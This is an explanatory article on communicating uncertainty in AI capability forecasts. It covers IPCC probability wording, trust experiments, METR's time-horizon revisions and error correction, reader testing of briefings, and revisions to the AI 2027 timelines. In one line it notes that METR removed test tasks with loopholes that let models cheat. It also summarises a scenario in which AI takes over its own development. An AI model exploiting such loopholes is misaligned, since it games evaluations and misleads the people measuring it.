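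A short summary can easily lose both the probability of a forecast and the confidence behind it. In the same Lords exchange, Lord Tarassenko mentioned the second International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment guided by 100 experts and published that day. He said a key finding was that general-purpose AI capabilities "are improving more quickly than anticipated". This compares recent progress with expectations, so its meaning depends on whose expectations he meant. It gives peers no probability for any future capability and no rating of the evidence, yet he used it to argue for a commission on superintelligence. The commission may be a good idea, but a peer judging its urgency would have needed both the probability and the rating.

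### How readers interpret the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) ran the best-known test of the IPCC's scale, described in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*. They showed 223 volunteers at an American university 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers moved a slider to the probability they thought the report's authors had in mind, and gave the lowest and highest values that would fit.

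One group saw only the words, and another could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time by clicking a button. The other two groups read sentences that included a numerical range next to the word. The table below combines the groups by whether their sentences included numbers.

| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median answer without numbers | Median answer with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
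| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, people interpreted every extreme term as closer to 50% than intended, and their median estimate was the same for "very unlikely" as for "unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The results for the negative terms may exaggerate the problem, because some of the sentences using them contained awkward double negatives, such as saying it was very unlikely that heat waves would not become more frequent.

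Putting numbers in the sentence reduced the share of answers outside the IPCC's range from 53% to 41%, a useful improvement but still a high error rate for readers who had the correct range in front of them. The clickable table helped much less. Only 6% of the people who had it gave a range for "very likely" entirely above 90%, compared with 3% of those who saw only the words. So a forecaster who defines "likely" in an annex shouldn't expect many readers to use the definition.

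The pattern holds well beyond one American campus. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes a follow-up with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages, where people's answers in every sample were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. For the extreme terms, printing the numerical range beside the word raised the share of correct answers from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely". It also made answers more similar across languages, which matters because governments negotiate about AI internationally. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations differed from the IPCC's definitions much more than British readers' did.

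Another approach is to fit the definitions to how readers already use the terms. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) worked out new ranges from how Americans use the four terms in daily life, then checked them against answers from Australia and Britain. About 40% of answers matched the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. The designers of the UK yardstick also chose ranges close to an average reader's understanding.

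Not everyone at the IPCC saw a need for change. Verma, Howgego and Padma quote N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft a summary for policymakers, as saying that officials from 195 countries understood the terms and that none "raised any serious objection". But people who misunderstand a familiar word have no reason to object to it. Budescu and colleagues call this an "illusion of communication", in which each person assumes that others understand the word the same way.

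### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Forecasters often leave out ranges because they worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this concern in four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website with 1,531.

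In the first experiment, one group read that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. In place of the range, a third group saw a sentence saying that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". Trust in the number averaged 4.52 out of 7 with no uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Only the sentence lowered trust by a statistically significant amount.

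The researchers then combined the four online experiments. They measured effects with d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers (the standard deviation).

| What readers saw | Effect on trust in the number | Effect on trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | d = −0.15 | d = −0.03 |
| A sentence saying the number is uncertain | d = −0.55 | d = −0.21 |

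If answers follow a bell curve, a d of −0.55 means about 71% of the comparison group trusted the number more than the average person who saw the sentence did. For a d of −0.15, the share is 56%, where 50% would mean no difference. On the BBC website, readers who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1% noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

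Adding the word "estimated" to a number did no harm, but it did not convey that the number was uncertain. In one experiment, a range reduced trust in the number when it appeared without a central figure, but not when it followed one. A forecaster should therefore write "12 hours (5 to 66)" rather than "an estimated 12 hours" or "between 5 and 66 hours".

These experiments were about present facts, but Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also tested a forecast. They told some of their 2,309 British participants that COVID-19 would kill about 591 people a day in the coming week, with or without a range of 371 to 1,081. Adding this wide range had no significant effect on trust in the number or its source. In a larger study of 10,519 people in 12 countries, a range lowered trust in a current hospital statistic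 by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. A vague sentence about the uncertainty lowered it by 0.26 points and also slightly reduced trust in the source.

Kerr and colleagues cite a contrary result from a COVID-19 experiment, in which people who saw predicted deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. Average responses can also hide disagreement. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older research on ranges for environmental health risks, in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8–20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

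Two reviews that combine many studies suggest that communicating uncertainty has small effects overall. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found no overall effect on trust in the source across 28 studies, 23 of which had null results. Most of the studies used made-up situations with no real communicator, so they provide little evidence about how people respond to a minister whom half the audience already distrusts. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (d = 0.09), while reporting disagreement among experts, as the phrase "some experts believe" does, had a small negative effect on attitudes (d = −0.12).

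A confidence rating may reduce trust more than a range does. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, found that people trusted information less and used it less when told that the evidence behind it was of low or uncertain quality. That reaction is right when the evidence for an AI forecast is weak, and a forecaster who omits the rating to avoid it is asking for more trust than the evidence deserves.

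### Rewriting the minister's sentence

Leong's sentence can be rewritten with a defined event, a date, a probability and a confidence rating. The probabilities here are invented to illustrate the format and are not a forecast:

> We think it unlikely (about 30%, reasonable range 10–50%) that by 31 December 2030 any AI system will do nearly all computer-based work at least as well as leading human experts. We have low confidence in this estimate because experts disagree widely and no test covers most of that work.

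Berger could hardly have thanked the minister for saying this was expected. She could have quoted only the top of the range, but "as high as 50%" would still be much closer to the minister's meaning than "expected". She could also have asked who the experts were, so the government should have that list ready.

Most of the extra words define the event, and that definition may help readers as much as the number does. Budescu and colleagues noticed that people gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about the "most extreme" hot nights and cold days than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level. The sentences differed in other ways too, but a vague event may sound more probable because readers can imagine more ways for it to happen.

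A forecast of a date can use the same format. The example briefing in the previous section gave a forecast that the time horizon would reach 160 hours between May 2028 and May 2029. It could add probabilities, for example "about 60% between these dates, 15% earlier and 25% later". An official would then know that if the date falls outside the range, it is more likely to be late than early.

Officials also need to know how much the event would matter. R Street's *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty is Vital to Improve Climate Literacy* (2021) calls likelihood only half the information, since an unlikely event with severe consequences can be the bigger risk. For example, a 5% chance of losing £100 billion is an expected loss of £5 billion, while a 60% chance of losing £1 billion is an expected loss of £0.6 billion. People tend to take a probability word to mean a higher chance when the event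 is severe, so a briefing should describe the consequences in a separate sentence.

### The case against false precision

British intelligence analysts use words because most of their judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. Many AI forecasts don't rest on such data either. Budescu and colleagues, who favour numbers, accept that words also make it easier for authors with different views to agree on a sentence. An international panel of 100 experts might never settle on one probability for superintelligence.

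A forecaster's track record limits how precise a probability can sensibly be. Checking whether events given a 60% chance really happen 60% of the time, give or take w, takes roughly

n = 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 / w²

comparable forecasts. For a margin of 10 percentage points (w = 0.1), that is about 100 forecasts, and for a margin of one point it is nearly 10,000. No AI forecaster has anything like 10,000 comparable forecasts to check, so "61%" claims a skill that nobody could have demonstrated. Rounding to the nearest 10% is more honest, except close to 0% and 100%, where the difference between 1% and 5% can matter a great deal.

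Ranges can be falsely precise as well. In the 2009 experiment, one group saw narrower ranges than the IPCC's, and their own ranges for "very likely" shrank from 23 percentage points to 11, so readers apparently take the width seriously. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a review, notes that people may prefer advice with a narrower range, which gives forecasters a reason to publish ranges narrower than their evidence supports.

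People can also repeat a number without its caveats, as the British press did with AISI's doubling time. A minister could just as easily quote "30%" in a speech without its range and confidence rating. This is a real drawback of using numbers. But if the forecaster offers only a word, each reader will assign it their own probability. The experiments show that these probabilities differ widely, and nobody can correct one that a minister never states.

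When the evidence is very weak, the range should be very wide. Even a range like "somewhere between 10% and 80%" is useful, because an official can learn from it that they should neither ignore the possibility nor count on it. If the forecaster can't say what would count as the event happening, they should publish the sentence without a probability until someone has defined the event.

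## Briefing officials and reporters and testing what they understood

Most of the experiments on wording and charts used students or online volunteers. Officials often know more about the subject than either group, and some have a government's position to defend. A few studies have tested officials directly, mostly on aid programmes and climate change.

### How officials respond to evidence

Many officials want research findings. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2020), a study in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, found that mayors and other local officials would pay their own money to learn the results of policy evaluations, and that they changed their beliefs after learning them.

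It is less clear that officials take in how certain a finding is. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) tested this with 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest worked for aid agencies or did research. Senior officials often rely on briefings from people like these.

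Participants spread probabilities over the possible effects of an invented programme to raise school enrolment. They then saw the results of two studies, some with narrow confidence intervals and some with wide ones, and spread the probabilities again. Someone who follows the rules of probability gives an uncertain study less weight. In the simplest case,

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study's result − old estimate)

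k = v²/(v² + s²)

Here v is how unsure the reader was before seeing the study and s is how uncertain the study's result is, both measured as standard deviations. Suppose an official expects enrolment to rise by 2 percentage points, with v = 1, and a study finds a rise of 4. If s = 1, then k = 1/2 and the official should now expect a rise of 3 points. If s = 2, then k = 1/5 and the official should expect a rise of only 2.4 points.

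The participants paid less attention to the width of the interval than this rule requires. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six typical studies, the biases they measured would leave someone with a 95% range 2.2 percentage points wide, when the evidence justified a range of 3.2 points. But the data are noisy. The direct comparison of wide and narrow intervals was statistically significant in only one of three analyses, and only 55% of the answers implied a k between 0 and 1. The policymakers' biases were not measurably different from the researchers', but the policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain, even though they said they knew less about the programmes.

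When participants divided up real money, seeing wide intervals reduced the share they gave to cash transfers by 8.4 percentage points, and seeing higher estimates raised it by 7.1. But the higher estimates raised it by about as much when the intervals were wide as when they were narrow. An official could likewise give less weight to an AI forecast because it is uncertain and still take its most alarming number at face value.

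In a follow-up, 877 online workers bid tokens for study results of different precision. The table compares their average bids with what someone following the rules of probability would have bid.

| How the workers learned the precision | Most precise result | Least precise result |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | 22.4 | 17.4 |
| Sample size | 25.9 | 14.6 |
| Ideal bid | 39.8 | 4.9 |

The workers also bid more for a 99% interval than for the equivalent 95% interval, although both contain the same information. Seeing sample sizes brought their bids somewhat closer to the ideal. An AI briefing could therefore add "this estimate depends on about 30 long tasks" to its range, although nobody has tried this on officials.

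Officials can also be slow to accept a forecast. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, in *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, tested 217 policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference, including eight heads of delegation. The policymakers first gave probabilities for four ranges of warming by 2100, and only 18% gave probabilities that added up to 100%. They then saw climate model forecasts for a particular path of emissions and gave probabilities for that path. About 19% adopted the forecasts almost exactly, while 18% didn't change their answers.

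Bosetti and colleagues suggest that negotiators may have been reluctant to depart from their country's position. Some participants may also have doubted that emissions would follow the assumed path, and so answered a different question from the one asked. Readers of a conditional AI forecast could easily do the same.

Each policymaker saw one of three charts. The first showed the average forecast and a box covering 90% of the models' forecasts, the second added dots for the models outside the box, and the third had a dot for every model. Those who saw the third chart gave answers closer to the forecasts, except for warming above 4°C. The choice of chart made no significant difference among 140 business students, so testing only on students would have missed the third chart's advantage.

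### Confident and wrong

In *When IPCC graphs can foster or bias understanding*, Fischer, van den Broek and colleagues (2020) tested whether decision-makers could read two published climate charts. Their 110 participants came from government bodies and non-governmental organisations in 54 countries. One chart used longer bars for greater health risks, and 76% answered a question about it correctly. In the other, shorter bars meant more frequent heat extremes, and only 41% answered correctly. The most common wrong answer was northern Europe, the least affected region, which had the tallest bars.

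Many of them didn't realise they had misread the second chart. Only half of those who were completely certain of their answer were right. People who felt more certain were also more satisfied with the charts, so a test of a briefing needs questions with right answers, and asking officials "Was this clear?" is a poor substitute.

### Studies of AI forecasts

No published experiment appears to have tested whether officials understand an AI trend chart or timeline. The closest is a survey experiment on the American public by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, which UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) summarises. They surveyed 2,440 adults in March 2024 and told some of them that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group got no timeline.

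UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that shorter timelines generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs or more supportive of policies such as retraining. Only the group given the 2060 date was significantly more worried than the control group, perhaps because that date seemed more believable. The experiment measured attitudes and expectations, so it can't show whether people misunderstood the early dates or understood and rejected them.

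Research on officials and AI has the same gap. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed local policymakers about what they expected from AI and how they wanted to regulate it. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (LSE, 2024) describes an experiment in which emails containing stories about AI engaged US state legislators as well as emails containing factual information did. A briefing can therefore open with a concrete case without losing its readers, but someone still has to check what they learned from it.

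### What user testing changed at the IPCC

The IPCC put several years of work into the charts for its Sixth Assessment Report. *Co-designing engaging and accessible data visualisations* (Morelli, Johansen and colleagues, 2021) describes a process in which designers, scientists and users work on a chart together. The cognitive psychologist Jordan Harold led the user testing, according to Nightingale's *Communicating Climate Risk*.

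Testing doesn't always lead to a better published chart. PreventionWeb describes a user study of three of the panel's graphics, which covered emissions trends, the feasibility of climate measures and investment needs. Only the emissions graphic went into the report in revised form. An office that tests a chart the day before publication will probably have to publish it whatever the result, so it needs to test the chart while there is still time to redesign it.

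General design rules can't replace testing. Fischer and colleagues concluded that charts should match readers' expectations, for example by using a taller bar for a larger quantity. But their two charts also differed in other ways, and the harder one had unclear labels and an unevenly spaced axis. A newer project at IWM, a German research institute, found no clear effect from matching charts to expectations, but emphasising one central message made people more aware of how well they had understood a chart. This somewhat supports giving each chart a single message, but it doesn't show which message readers will take away.

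### What reporters do with a press release

Many errors in science news are already in the press release. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 releases from British universities with the journal articles behind them and with 668 resulting news stories. The table gives the share of stories that went further than the journal article.

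| Type of exaggeration | When the release exaggerated | When the release did not |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% |
| Claims about cause and effect | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal results to people | 86% | 10% |

This study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration. Some findings may tempt both press officers and reporters to exaggerate. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) describes a later randomised trial that several of the same researchers ran with nine press offices and 312 releases. The researchers suggested more accurate headlines for some releases, and for others a sentence on whether the research could show cause and effect.

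The press offices did not always adopt the suggestions, which weakened the comparison. Of the news stories from releases assigned a caveat, 15% included one, compared with 10% of the others, and the difference could be due to chance. When the release actually contained a caveat, 20% of stories included one, compared with almost none when it did not. That second comparison is not properly randomized, because press officers chose which caveats to keep. But the trial found no sign that accurate headlines or caveats reduced the amount of news coverage, which is the usual argument against them. It also suggests that news stories will usually omit a caveat written as a separate sentence, even when the press office includes it.

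A Sky News story from 25 February 2026, which Coast FM republished, kept more of the caveats than most stories did. The reporter used the misleading phrase "twice as good" about AI, but further down gave the 50% success rate and explained that AIs at that rate "fail as often as they succeed". The reporter added that a business relying on such an AI wouldn't last long.

The story also called the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extremely large but left out METR's figures of about 5 and 66 hours. Joel Becker, a METR researcher, told Sky that staff were "increasingly nervous about the measurements" they were publishing. Sky probably used the quote partly because it was vivid. If Becker had included the two figures in that sentence, the story might have included them too.

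Without numbers, the reporter overcorrected in one place and wrote that progress "could just as easily be slowing down". A wide interval for one model doesn't make a slowdown as likely as a speed-up, and Becker said in the same story that progress appeared to be accelerating. Anyone briefing a reporter should therefore separate uncertainty about the newest model from uncertainty about the trend.

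The Government Analysis Function's guidance *Communicating quality, uncertainty and change* encourages UK government statisticians to explain what uncertainty means for people who use a figure, and to make clear whether a change since the last figure is real or could be noise. For a time horizon, that could mean writing "This estimate is too uncertain to show which of the two newest models is ahead."

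### One page with four facts

A briefing for officials and reporters should fit on one page, with the main sentences at the top and a chart below. Before writing it, the forecaster chooses four facts that a reader must not lose. The doubling time doesn't need a place on the list, because the press usually keeps it. The facts that need protecting are the ones that limit the numbers:

- The hours are how long the task takes a person.
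- The model succeeds about half the time.
- The estimate has a wide range.
- The forecast depends on the pace continuing.

A reporter may quote only one sentence, so each number should share a sentence with the fact that limits it. For an invented model with a 10-hour time horizon in January 2027, the page could begin:

> In tests, the best AI model measured so far succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 10 hours. The true figure could be from about 5 to 20 hours, because the test has only about 30 tasks that long. If this figure keeps doubling every four months, as it has since 2023, it will reach about 80 hours by January 2028.

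The phrase "measured so far" matters because METR doesn't test every leading model. In May 2026, it listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without a time horizon. Giving the full title of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues also conveys a caveat, because the title includes the warning "getting harder to measure".

Some officials will see the page only through an AI summary. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports a Penta Group survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, in which 42% said they were most likely to turn to AI for background research on policies and issues. The forecaster can ask several chatbots for a three-sentence summary of the page and check whether each includes the four facts. If any are missing, moving them into the page's first sentences may help.

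### A test with 50 readers per version

The test compares two versions of the page. Version A puts the success rate and the range in notes at the bottom, and version B puts them in the opening sentences, as above. A computer randomly assigns 100 readers who resemble the intended audience, such as civil servants from other departments, to one version or the other. Each question has four answers, and the wrong ones are based on the common misreadings of METR's chart.

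| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what takes 10 hours to do the task? | A skilled person | The AI model |
| Out of 20 such tasks, how many would you expect the model to complete? | About 10 | All 20 |
| Which other figure would fit the estimate: 2, 18 or 40 hours, or none of these? | 18 hours | None of these |
| What does the forecast imply for January 2028? | 80 hours if the pace continues | 80 hours whatever happens |

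If a share p of n readers answers correctly, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If 80% of 50 readers answer correctly, the margin of error is 11 percentage points either way. The margin for the difference between the two versions is larger, at about 18 points, because chance affects both scores. A test with 50 readers per version can therefore detect a large improvement but not a small one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from 60% to 80%, the forecaster would need about 80 readers per version. Detecting an improvement from 70% to 80% would take about 290 per version.

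Suppose the aim is for 80% of readers to get each fact right. A pass mark of 40 out of 50 would be too strict, since a page that exactly met the aim would fail any given question about four times in ten through bad luck. With a pass mark of 35, the same page would pass a question 97% of the time, while a page that only 60% of readers understood would pass about 10% of the time. The results might look like this:

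| Fact | Version A, correct out of 50 | Version B, correct out of 50 | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human hours | 31 | 39 | 16 (−2 to 34) |
| Success rate | 28 | 42 | 28 (11 to 45) |
| Range | 22 | 33 | 22 (3 to 41) |
| Condition on the growth | 36 | 38 | 4 (−13 to 21) |

Version B is clearly better on the success rate. Both versions worded the fact about human hours identically, so the 16-point difference there may well be chance. With four comparisons, there is almost a one-in-five chance that at least one will look significant even if the versions are equally good, so the forecaster should choose the most important question in advance. Version B also falls two readers short of the pass mark on the range. The forecaster should rewrite the sentence about the range and test it on new people, since the first group has already seen the questions.

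Few offices can recruit 100 officials, but even five interviews are worthwhile. If a third of readers would make a particular mistake, there is an 87% chance that at least one of five will make it. If only one reader in ten would make it, the chance is 41%. Interviews can catch the worst problems before a larger test, but five people are too few to show that readers will understand a page.

### When a good score misleads

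Readers can repeat a caveat correctly and then ignore it in a decision. To check for this, the test can include a practical question: "Your team has 20 of these tasks and enough staff to redo four. Can you safely give all 20 to the model?" The answer is no, because about ten will fail. Suppose 42 of the 50 readers of version B know the success rate, but 19 of those 42 answer yes to the practical question. Then only 23 readers, or 46%, both know the rate and use it. The practical question should come first, because a question about the success rate would remind readers of it.

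Checking whether readers use the range takes a different test, one suggested by Vivalt and Coville's design. Half the readers see "10 hours (8 to 12)", the other half see "10 hours (2 to 50)", and everyone says how large a reserve they would set aside in case the estimate is wrong. If both groups set aside about the same amount, they are probably ignoring the range, even if they can recite it.

Multiple-choice scores also include lucky guesses. With four options, people who don't know the answer will guess it about a quarter of the time, so a score of 80% means that only about 73% knew it. People who volunteer to be tested are also probably keener than those who will receive the briefing. Only 11% of the decision-makers whom Fischer and colleagues invited completed their survey, and the researchers suspect that officials in general would do worse.

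Readers usually take such a test with the page in front of them, while a minister may hear about the forecast from an adviser who read it yesterday. In a stricter test, the reader explains the forecast to a colleague the next day, without the page, and the colleague then answers the four questions. This is harder to organise but closer to how a forecast ends up in a speech.

Finally, a low score on the forecast question may reflect disagreement. The Paris negotiators may have understood the climate models' forecasts and still given their own view. The test should therefore ask separately what the page forecasts and what the reader expects. An official who answers "80 hours if the pace continues" to the first question and "30 hours" to the second has understood the page and disagrees with it.

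## Revising a forecast and correcting an error

Even a clear briefing page goes out of date, and someone has to update its numbers. Suppose an agency forecasts a time horizon of 80 hours by January 2028 and later lowers the forecast to 60 hours. It could have done so for any of four reasons.

| Reason | What happened | Was 80 wrong when published? |
|---|---|---|
| New data | Two new models came in below the trend line | No |
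| New method | The testers replaced some tasks with better ones | No, but the new figure is better |
| Error | Someone typed a wrong number into a spreadsheet | Yes |
| Changed opinion | The forecaster now expects a shortage of chips | No, though it may have been a poor judgement |

Forecasters revise a forecast when they have new data or methods, correct it when they find an error, and issue a new one when their opinion changes. Readers tend to treat all three as admissions of failure. Some newspapers treated Imperial College's Report 9 this way in March 2020, although its estimate for an uncontrolled epidemic had not changed. If an agency just writes "updated" next to the new number, readers can't tell which of the three happened.

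### METR's new tasks

METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025. In January 2026, it released a larger task suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Most of the removed or changed tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model cheat, so this change of method also corrected some errors.

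METR re-estimated 14 models and published the old and new values side by side. Four of them show what happened to the trend.

| Model | Old 50% time horizon | New 50% time horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

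The estimate for the older model fell and the estimates for the newer ones rose, which made the trend line steeper. The old values give 5.7 doublings from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, and the new ones give 6.5. About four fifths of the difference comes from lowering the estimate for GPT-4, which was almost three years old. The revision changed the estimate of earlier progress, so a headline saying that AI progress had sped up in January would have been wrong.

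The size of the change also depends on the period. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and its estimate since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. The estimate since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR had to keep the old values for the earliest models. The doubling time since 2023 is about 20% shorter on the new suite, which makes the pace of progress 26% faster, though METR described it as 20% more rapid.

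METR changed its testing software at the same time as its tasks. To separate the two effects, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software, and concluded that the software explained only a small part of the revision. An agency that changes two things at once should do the same check, or readers can't know what caused the new number.

Sometimes a revision weakens an old number without supplying a new one. In 2025, METR reported that experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI, with an interval of 2% to 39%. In a February update, METR (2026) wrote that developers were probably getting more of a speed-up by then. But METR had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. It therefore called the new data "very weak evidence" for the size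 of the increase. Officials should have stopped quoting the 19% as current after that update, even without a replacement figure.

### The mistake in the curve

On 20 February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. On 3 March, it lowered the estimate to about 12 hours because it had found a mistake in its calculation.

METR's method is meant to find the curve that makes a model's passes and failures most likely. METR explains that the computer had been maximising something slightly different:

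10 × (fit to the results) − β²

β is the steepness of the curve. Statisticians call a penalty such as β² regularization, and use it to keep a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. Here it made every curve a little too flat. Going from β = 1 to β = 0.9 reduces β² by 0.19, so the flatter curve would score better overall whenever it worsened the fit by less than 0.019.

The error flattened the curve, which made strong models' 50% time horizons too high. Fixing it lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. For weak models, the error tended to make 50% time horizons too low, and it generally made 80% time horizons too low as well. Announcing only that "time horizons were too high" would therefore have misled anyone using the 80% figures.

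The mistake made the trend slightly too steep, and it also affects the January figures. Opus 4.6 came out 1,059 days after GPT-4. If GPT-4's time horizon is 3.5 minutes, a rough calculation puts the doubling time between the two models at 133 days with the wrong figure for Opus 4.6 and 138 days with the right one. This difference is small compared with the change caused by the new tasks.

METR announced the new task suite in a long post with tables, but the log entry for the mistake on its live chart page reads, in full, "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." An official who checked that page on 3 March would not have learned the size or direction of the effect. METR apparently also announced the fix on X, and its progress report lists a "modelling error correction" among METR's publications. The full explanation came later in March in the modelling note, which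 is thorough and also covers a search for other weaknesses in the method.

### What the news did with the changes

The corrected figure for Opus 4.6 reached some journalists. The newsletter Understanding AI reported it as 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, and pointed out that this one result had contributed a lot to the impression that progress was speeding up.

The January revision was reported less accurately. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, said the most relevant news was that METR's estimates of progress had "gotten a lot faster", and gave the old estimate as a doubling time of seven months. But seven months was the average since 2019, which the new task suite had left unchanged. The post was comparing estimates that differed in both method and the period they covered.

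By November, a Newsroom America story on METR's latest results had attributed the revised doubling time of four months to the original chart. A reader would conclude that the estimate had never changed. METR can't prevent every mistake like this, but it can make them less likely by printing each chart's version and date next to the doubling time.

### AI 2027 and its dates

The best-known changes of opinion in AI forecasting come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which AI takes over its own development during 2027, with two endings, one more hopeful than the other.

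They described it both as a scenario and as something close to a prediction. They called it their "best guess", said that it depicted "one of many possible futures", and gave predictive accuracy as their goal. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. (The median is the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance.)

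The most likely year for an event can be far from the median, the year by which its cumulative chance passes 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. The most likely single year is 2027, but the median is 2029. If a newspaper reports 2027 and then, a year later, reports 2029, the forecaster will seem to have pushed the event back two years, even though the probabilities haven't changed.

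Much of the coverage in January 2026 made this mistake, after the group published a new forecasting model. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Inc.'s *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) opened by saying he had predicted the end of the world for April 2027, and gave 2034 as his new date for superintelligence.

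The AI Futures Project replied with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists the errors by newspaper. Several newspapers had compared the group's old most likely year with a median or with the new model's output. Some had also attributed the date on the model's website to Kokotajlo, though it came from his colleague Eli Lifland's settings. The group accepted part of the blame because it had not reported its old medians very prominently, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first. It had also contacted the publications, but only one answered, and that one denied any error in its article.

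The dates really had moved later, though by less than the headlines implied. These are the two forecasters' medians for artificial general intelligence:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" back from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update lists reasons that cover three of the four kinds of change. It had results for new models. It also used METR's new task suite, which is partly why Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Finally, he lowered the 80% time horizon that he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6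 had impressed him. On a straight-line trend, that last change alone shortens the forecast by 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Listing the reasons separately is useful because a reader who trusts METR's data but not Kokotajlo's impressions can add those six months back.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecast dates slightly earlier again and added two methods that don't depend on time horizons.

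The November update was much larger. METR, in its assessment of Anthropic, had guessed that AI caused about 80% of the company's roughly twofold speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", which would let a company do without human researchers, to arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

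The post openly discusses why the model was wrong and warns that it may contain errors because it was meant to be published quickly. Its main weakness is that the update relies heavily on a single estimate from METR, which has a wide range and which outsiders can't properly check.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that many other people changed their forecasts in response to the same METR assessment. An official who saw several respected forecasters move in the same direction within two weeks might count each revision as separate evidence, but the revisions were largely based on that one assessment. Naam argued the opposite case that month, calculating that the time horizons in the original scenario were more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google found in their own work.

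The January move to later dates made headlines in national newspapers. The April and August updates seem to have received little coverage outside specialist newsletters and forums, so someone who follows AI only through newspapers could have believed for most of 2026 that the group was still pushing its dates back. Regular updates at announced times might help, because a change is less newsworthy when readers expect one. The group began planning quarterly updates in April, but later ones have come out at irregular intervals.

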